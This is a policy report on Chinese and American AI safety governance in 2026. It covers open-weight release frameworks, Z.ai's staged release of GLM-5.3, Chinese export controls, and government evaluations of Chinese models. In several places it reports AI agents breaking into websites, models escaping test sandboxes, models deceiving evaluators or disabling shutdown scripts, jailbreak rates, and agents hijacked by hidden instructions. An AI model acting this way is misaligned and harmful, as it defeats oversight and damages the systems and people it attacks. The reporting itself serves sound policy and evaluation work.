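Open weights have some safety benefits. Researchers can check a developer's claims, look for hidden flaws and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights.

Open weights also help defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. An organisation under attack can run an open model on its own machines without waiting for a foreign company to approve its requests.

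Open weights also let a hospital analyse patient records without sending them elsewhere, and let developers adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Smaller firms and poorer countries can build on a frontier model without paying to train one. These benefits depend on how much the developer shares, since outsiders can't reproduce a model's training from the weights alone.

Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions the attention that open release brought DeepSeek. It also mentions the chip shortage, which makes it hard for start-ups to serve many users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware to run the models.

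### How the framework adapts to open weights

Tse and colleagues go through the six stages of the general framework and replace the steps that no longer work once the weights are public.

| Stage | What changes after open release | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | It cannot see misuse, and fixes reach only users who install them | Consider misuse and accidents caused by openness |
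| Thresholds | Monitoring and access limits no longer absorb part of the risk | Treat a lower level of capability as dangerous |
| Analysis | There are many possible modified versions | Test the worst version someone could make |
| Evaluation | Controlled access, the usual answer for a yellow-zone model, disappears | Consider staged or restricted release |
| Mitigation | Identity checks and filters no longer apply | Build in protection before release and work with hosting sites |
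| Governance | Its committees have no authority over later users | Keep internal controls and help others set up their own |

The thresholds are lower because the assessor should consider what a well-resourced group could do with the weights after retraining them, not how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. Removing safeguards also tends to make a bigger difference in larger models, so a developer should estimate that difference before deciding how large a model to train.

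Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, so two developers could both claim to follow their advice and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

### Before, during and after release

The most durable protection is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to reactivate. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted malicious retraining much better than models patched afterwards, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model dangerous documents to work with, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which ability.

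Protection added after training is weaker. Unlearning techniques, for example, are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but often only hide it. Researchers have defeated leading ones by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Before release, evaluators should therefore try to tamper with the model themselves, with full access to its weights. They should also estimate its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what is already available elsewhere. Models that surpass the best closed models need the most intensive tests and an outside audit. Those at the same level need standard evaluations, and those well below it need only light checks.

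The developer can then release a green-zone model in full, provided that modified versions would also be acceptably safe. For a yellow-zone model, the developer could give approved researchers access, restrict downloads or host the model itself while it considers publishing the weights. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer has few options. It can watch modified versions on public sites, look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed models and try to trace copies through hidden marks in the weights, though determined users can remove these. Hosting sites could check the identity of people who download a model. If assessors move a published model into the red zone, the only response Tse and colleagues can recommend is action by the wider ecosystem.

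Responsibility after release is also unsettled. Under the EU's rules, someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's capabilities or systemic risk can become its legal "provider" and take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for harmful modifications outside the EU.

### Should loss of control have been left out?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

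There is a reasonable case for this. Whether a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown depends mainly on how its developer trained it, and publishing the weights doesn't change that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though their weights were unpublished. Outside researchers can also study an open model for signs of deception and may find problems that its developer missed.

The omission is harder to defend once something has gone wrong. If a closed model starts ignoring orders to stop, its developer can switch it off for everyone, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope people install it. Open weights would also make it easier for an agent to copy itself, because it could download them instead of stealing them. Someone adapting an open model could also introduce problems without noticing, such as the dishonesty that Shanghai AI Lab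 produced with a few flawed examples.

GLM-5.3, for example, was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox in the Alibaba test that Colville describes. This doesn't show that openness made the model worse, so it doesn't refute the claim by Tse and colleagues. But people can now run GLM-5.3 in sandboxes that Z.ai did not build and cannot inspect.

Tse and colleagues also apply different standards of proof to misuse and loss of control. They want developers to assume the worst case for misuse because release is irreversible, but they wait for evidence on loss of control, although release is just as irreversible. They adopt the general framework's red lines for loss of control, so a developer should still suspend the release of a model that crosses one, but they give no specific advice on how openness should affect that judgement.

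### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than Z.ai had intended.

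In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) scored slightly lower. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4%. Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%) scored much higher.

Under the marginal-risk rule, these scores are mixed. GLM-5.3 matches or slightly exceeds the best closed models at finding flaws, but is worse at exploiting them. The scores probably understate the risk that open release adds, because a criminal could not easily get the same help from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

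Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It then widened access through subscriptions and its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described the model as downloadable on 22 October.

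Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence while it was still delaying the larger model's weights. That may have been reasonable if Flash was much worse at hacking, but the DeepLearning.AI article gives no hacking scores for it.

A two-week delay can give defenders a useful head start. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which could help maintainers fix them before attackers find them. But the delay could not make the safeguards permanent, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

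When Tse and colleagues present the staged release as good practice, Z.ai is partly assessing itself. They don't report what the security partners found or which result would have stopped the release. Because the two-week timetable was announced in advance, the process looks more like a preparation period than a test the model could fail. Z.ai had also trained the model to acquire a dangerous skill and then looked for ways to contain it, which is the opposite of the most durable approach under the framework.

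On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its GLM models had found. The company claimed more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software. The ledger was later removed in favour of state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that such disclosure depends on the government's approval, but doesn't report an official order to remove the ledger. Outsiders now find it harder to check how many flaws the models found and how serious they were.

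### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Concordia AI reported on 29 October 2026 that "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Moonshot can enforce such limits on its own service by refusing requests or blocking accounts, but not on copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. It could train a future model to refuse more hacking requests before publishing its weights, but users might train the refusals away.

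### How American developers decide

Z.ai's restrictions on access to GLM-5.3 lasted only until it released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid this problem by keeping the weights of their strongest models private, so their registration rules can stay in place for as long as they offer the models.

American developers that publish weights face the same choice as Z.ai. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers published a study in which they adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse. They compared the adapted models with existing open and closed ones to estimate how much danger a release would add. Tse and colleagues now recommend this kind of worst-case test, but neither they nor Axios mentions one for GLM-5.3.

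Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, published its own proposal for safer open release two weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues cite it to support opening access in stages, so that developers and defenders can see how people use a model before more people get it. They also cite Meta's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open models after release remain underdeveloped. Developers in both countries therefore have to do most of their safety work before release.

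### What TC260 asks of open-source communities

TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, according to Tse and colleagues. They should tell users about a model's risks and the security duties that come with downloading it, and state clearly which uses they prohibit.

This could help a careful company, but it won't stop someone who ignores the rules. Restrictions on use also tend to get lost when people modify a model and upload it again. Sites such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope are better placed to act, because they can remove a dangerous version or ask who is downloading it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests China may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the risks and benefits of open models.

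### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

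Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
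- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualify, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is below the size threshold but could still qualify through a ranking. More models may soon pass the threshold, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

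The controls would be lighter for open-weight releases. The commerce ministry told reporters it would grant automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, approving applications almost immediately. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Within a week, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

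For now, the main change for open weights is extra paperwork. But the government could later slow automatic licences or stop granting them, as The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, which would leave them less time for safety tests.

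The draft's list of prohibited exports matters more for catastrophic risk. According to Colville's summary in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the list includes AI that is highly successful at generating and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. If the ministries adopt this entry and apply it to general-purpose models, developers could not legally publish the weights of a sufficiently dangerous new model for download worldwide. The entry would then be the first binding Chinese rule on frontier models to depend directly on dangerous capabilities. Sandbox escape and self-replication also matter for loss of control.

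The rule would still cover only exports, so a company could use such a model in China. Foreign customers could also keep using models in the restricted category through a Chinese company's servers, because the ministry does not count API access as an export. The Indian Express describes this as a way to keep foreign users dependent on Chinese providers. API access also lets the provider monitor use and close accounts, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

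## What do foreign evaluators find when they test Chinese models?

In 2026 the American and British government evaluators put the best Chinese open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind leading American models. They also found that these models rarely refuse to help with hacking unless the request is openly malicious. The American evaluator, CAISI, has separately found that some Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, especially in Chinese. Capability, refusal of dangerous requests and political censorship are separate properties, though news reports often conflate them. For example, a model that censors history can still be good at refusing to write malware.

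### CAISI's tests, from DeepSeek to GLM

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

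In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5%.

CAISI's later reports express the gap in months, using a method from school and psychological testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the test results. It then looks for an older American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases.

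In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points by this method and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI says each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving one, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look comparable to American models only two months old, largely because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. But it scored only 44% on PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is unpublished, so developers can't easily prepare a model for it.

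CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA, with 91.4% against 90.9%, but scored 41.7% against 60.7% on PortBench. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran it on its own cloud servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

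### The British estimate for hacking

Later in July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of security experience. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The one UK AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

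| Evaluator | Model | How it was run | Ability | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | On CAISI's servers | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Not through Z.ai's service | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
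| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Not through Z.ai's service | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not through DeepSeek's service | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not through DeepSeek's service | Long simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. But UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

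UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their full abilities. It also warned against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking. A model four months behind the frontier at breaking into networks could be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all.

The Chinese models were also cheaper to run in the British tests. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could afford many more attempts with a cheaper, weaker model, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never complete.

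### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together and published their assessment on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so they used a hosted version, which limited them to a few tests.

On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

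K3 came closer in the long simulated attack, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected networks. But the average of 17 steps understates what a patient attacker could get from the model, since K3 completed the attack once.

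The American firm Frontier Security ran the August test in which Kimi K3 got around the limits of its sandbox but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the firm ran the test independently, using sandbox software that the UK AI Security Institute gives away, so the event is not a British government finding. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* also credit Frontier Security. However, a Reuters report carried by NDTV referred to a "UK AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which could suggest that the institute ran the test.

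### What Chinese models refuse

When CAISI used a common jailbreak in its 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on this kind of test. CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks that didn't state a harmful purpose, although it had up to 300 messages per task in which to stop. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise bad intentions when a user states them, but a competent criminal has no reason to state them.

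This probably also explains a result that looks inconsistent with CAISI's. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications, so those requests may have looked innocent too. SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology, which is a more worrying claim about biology than any of the government reports makes.

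CAISI assessed biology risks only by testing whether models refused sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show a gap in the safeguards, but not whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Kimi K3 also attempted every kind of attack in the joint test, and its safeguards did not interfere. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, but it complied after a few repeated requests.

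It isn't obvious that a model should refuse all such work. Security teams write exploits to test whether a flaw is dangerous, and American safeguards hindered Hugging Face after the July break-in.

The difference in refusals is also partly due to comparing open and closed models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' extra filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. That is a fair comparison for someone who plans to download GLM-5.2, but the version on Z.ai's own service might refuse more. People who download the model can also remove its refusals altogether, so the figures are a best case for the downloaded version.

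*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent, supports this reading. It compared two Chinese models and an American open-weight model with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude did better than all three, and its advantage was especially clear when an automated attacker adapted its approach to each model. Ubicloud has cloud services to sell, so the study deserves less weight than the government tests. Still, it suggests that a Western open-weight model can have some of the same problems.

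### Political bias, hijacking and data

CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Developers must satisfy China's content rules before they offer a chatbot to the public there, so stronger censorship in Chinese is unsurprising. This censorship matters to anyone who uses the model for news or history, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone misuse a pathogen.

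CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on their users' passwords.

Nine months later, none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, even though CAISI chose the best of 31 for each situation. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks eventually succeeded, after more attempts than it needed against other open models but fewer than against closed American ones. So not all Chinese models share the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025.

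These tests also don't measure what happens to data that customers send to a Chinese company. CAISI chose to run the downloaded weights itself instead of using Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services. UK AISI points out that a privately hosted open model sends no data back to its developer.

### Does CAISI present its results fairly?

The US government openly had a stake in the outcome when it tested DeepSeek. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company can't establish that about foreign AI in general. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to another phrase, "adversary AI", which presents the models as a threat before the reader sees any scores.

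The summary of the findings has a similar slant. CAISI announced that DeepSeek trailed in "performance, cost, security and adoption", which puts commercial success next to safety. The cost claim rested on one American model that was 35% cheaper, on average, at similar performance. The announcement also combined the censorship and hijacking results into one warning about national security, although they concern different dangers.

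There are good reasons to doubt that the scores themselves are biased. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its earlier finding. It later reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. CAISI also says it commits to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it can't pick the ones on which a Chinese model does badly.

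Outsiders mostly have to take CAISI's word for that, and the set of tests does change. CAISI replaced a test of abstract reasoning with ExploitBench between the DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 reports. Chinese models trail badly on both tests, so the swap doesn't look like an attempt to widen the gap. But nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, one of the tests that lowers the Chinese models' results most.

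Other evaluators have got results similar to CAISI's, which is the best check on its measurements. UK AISI used its own tasks and found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in hacking, though the two institutes work closely together and Britain is an American ally. Z.ai, which has the opposite interest, reported a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench when it announced GLM-5.3. The two governments gave GLM-5.2 24%, and CAISI alone gave it 21.4%. The private security firm Irregular also ran the model itself, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strongest on short, well-defined technical tasks, as UK AISI had. The capability measurements therefore look sound, and the criticism applies mainly to the conclusions that officials drew from them in 2025.

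### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions test American models, but no Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have published a report like CAISI's on a single American developer. Shanghai AI Lab included Claude, GPT and Gemini models in its 2025 report and judged them by the same yellow lines as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance ranked Claude first for safety, and Concordia AI scores both countries' models together in its monitor. None presented the results as a contest between China and the United States.

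The reception was correspondingly quiet. AI Frontiers focused more on what the Shanghai report showed about Chinese institutions than on the American models' scores, and there is little sign that American developers responded to the findings about their own products.

Chinese evaluators also have less access to models than CAISI does. CAISI can download most leading Chinese models, and American companies let it test their models with the outer safeguards switched off. Shanghai AI Lab had to use the ordinary commercial versions of Claude and GPT. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. NDTV's account of the article mentioned no Chinese test of either model.

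## How do the Chinese and US governments view these risks, and what do they share?

Chinese leaders now say publicly that people could lose control of AI, and they also worry about social stability and cyber attacks. They reject American calls for a slowdown, and so does President Trump, though some American companies and members of Congress want one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. There is no public sign yet that either government has sent the other a test result or an incident report.

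### What Chinese leaders have said

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to MIRI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes that this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. His warning at a Politburo study session in January was about future technologies in general.

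Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor, noticed how prominent the risks were in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end or fit it into one sentence with other topics. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as distant.

Officials became more specific in September. On September 1, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. On September 13, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay with different priorities. Thorbecke writes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats. Thorbecke found no mention of human extinction,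 though Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the essay did touch on existential risks. Chen's job is to deal with spies and political threats, so his list is weak evidence of how the whole leadership ranks the dangers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on American laboratories to "pace" frontier development so that safeguards could keep up. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to CNA, a Singaporean news broadcaster. Two Chinese state newspapers also attacked the proposal. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before deciding whom to invite, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

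### What "loss of control" means in Beijing

Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what alignment researchers mean by the phrase. These researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and they worry about a very capable system that acts against people's wishes and can't be stopped. In Chinese policy, "controllable" (可控) can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

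An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, suggests that human control also includes preserving people's own judgement and power. People could lose this kind of control without any AI rebelling, by letting machines make more and more of their decisions. Some Americans share this worry. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI.

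Xi came closer to the researchers' meaning when he distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) in the speech. Arcesati takes this as a possible hint that he is worried about flaws in the design of models. Two months later, TC260's framework listed models that deceive evaluators and disable shutdown scripts, so Chinese technical officials clearly have these dangers in mind, even if Xi's own meaning remains uncertain.

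### How seriously does Beijing take the danger?

MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It believes that China is willing to coordinate, and has collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

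MIRI's collection shows that official concern goes back several years and isn't limited to one person. But MIRI picked encouraging statements, and the starkest ones, about human extinction, come from scientists who don't speak for the government. The officials mostly call for global rules, which requires little of China.

China's actions provide some support for MIRI's view. The government has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, and its proposed export bans cover AI that is very good at escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. The bans are ambiguous evidence, however. In July, when they were only a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about alignment or about losing Chinese know-how to foreigners.

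CNA gives an older example of caution from 2023, when Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. This shows that the state can hold back products, but it is not evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because the rules are mainly about content.

Schaefer offered a different explanation on the Trivium China Podcast, arguing that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. This fits the events of September, when Beijing dismissed the proposed slowdown and agreed to a dialogue on AI risks within two weeks. China also has a reason to protect its open-weight models. According to the podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese ones, which gives China influence that it would lose by restricting them.

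After Xi's speech in July, Schaefer predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. October's export proposal partly matched her prediction, although it would normally make licences for open weights automatic. Her account is hard to disprove because it can explain both cooperation and refusal. A better test would be whether China ever holds back one of its own models from domestic release because of what the model can do.

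No Chinese rule requires that yet, which is the best argument for the sceptics. Lingua Sinica, for example, argues that China's practice on AI safety falls short of its rhetoric. Developers have no binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and few publish such tests. Lu, who is less sceptical, also writes that China imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models and that its change of tone may be opportunistic. Xi's speech is so recent that a lack of new laws doesn't prove much, but the party promised in July 2024 to oversee AI safety, so officials have had more than two years to act.

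On balance, Schaefer's account fits the evidence best. The Chinese government's concern is specific enough to shape technical guidance, but so far it has not outweighed the government's wish to spread AI throughout the economy. The sceptics are right about what developers currently have to do.

### A divided American position

The American government's statements are also inconsistent. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed careful watching. VOA also reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet after meeting Xi, he said they both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

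Schaefer recalls that the Trump administration refused to limit the pace of frontier AI development partly because China was not slowing down. Chinese state media rejected the same idea because it would preserve America's lead. Each government's refusal therefore gives the other a reason not to slow down.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, wants to cooperate with China while keeping the American lead in AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes that Trump's confidence in this lead makes him readier to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI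 safety talks*. If so, Trump's support could weaken as Chinese models catch up, even though talks would then matter more.

Some people outside the administration want much more. Amodei has published a second essay with a five-part proposal for AI legislation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Thorbecke is unimpressed by the slogan about pacing the frontier. More than a thousand people had signed up to it, though few seemed to know what it meant. She would rather governments forced companies to disclose the risks they are already finding.

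### How the dialogue began

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, Lu described the two countries' dialogue on AI as "still taking shape". In September, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the follow-up work will also take place within the trade talks. This gives the dialogue a regular venue and senior leaders, but neither leader runs an agency that tests models. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury. A dispute over tariffs or chips could also disrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen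 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington a few days after the New York talks. In nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised another exchange on risks and benefits by November and a communication channel for incidents. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

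The statements also use different names for the technology. The American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If a written agreement used the word in that sense, it would not cover an incident caused by today's agents.

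### What an incident channel could carry

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gives a good reason to have such a channel. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. The two governments would not first have to agree on how to test models.

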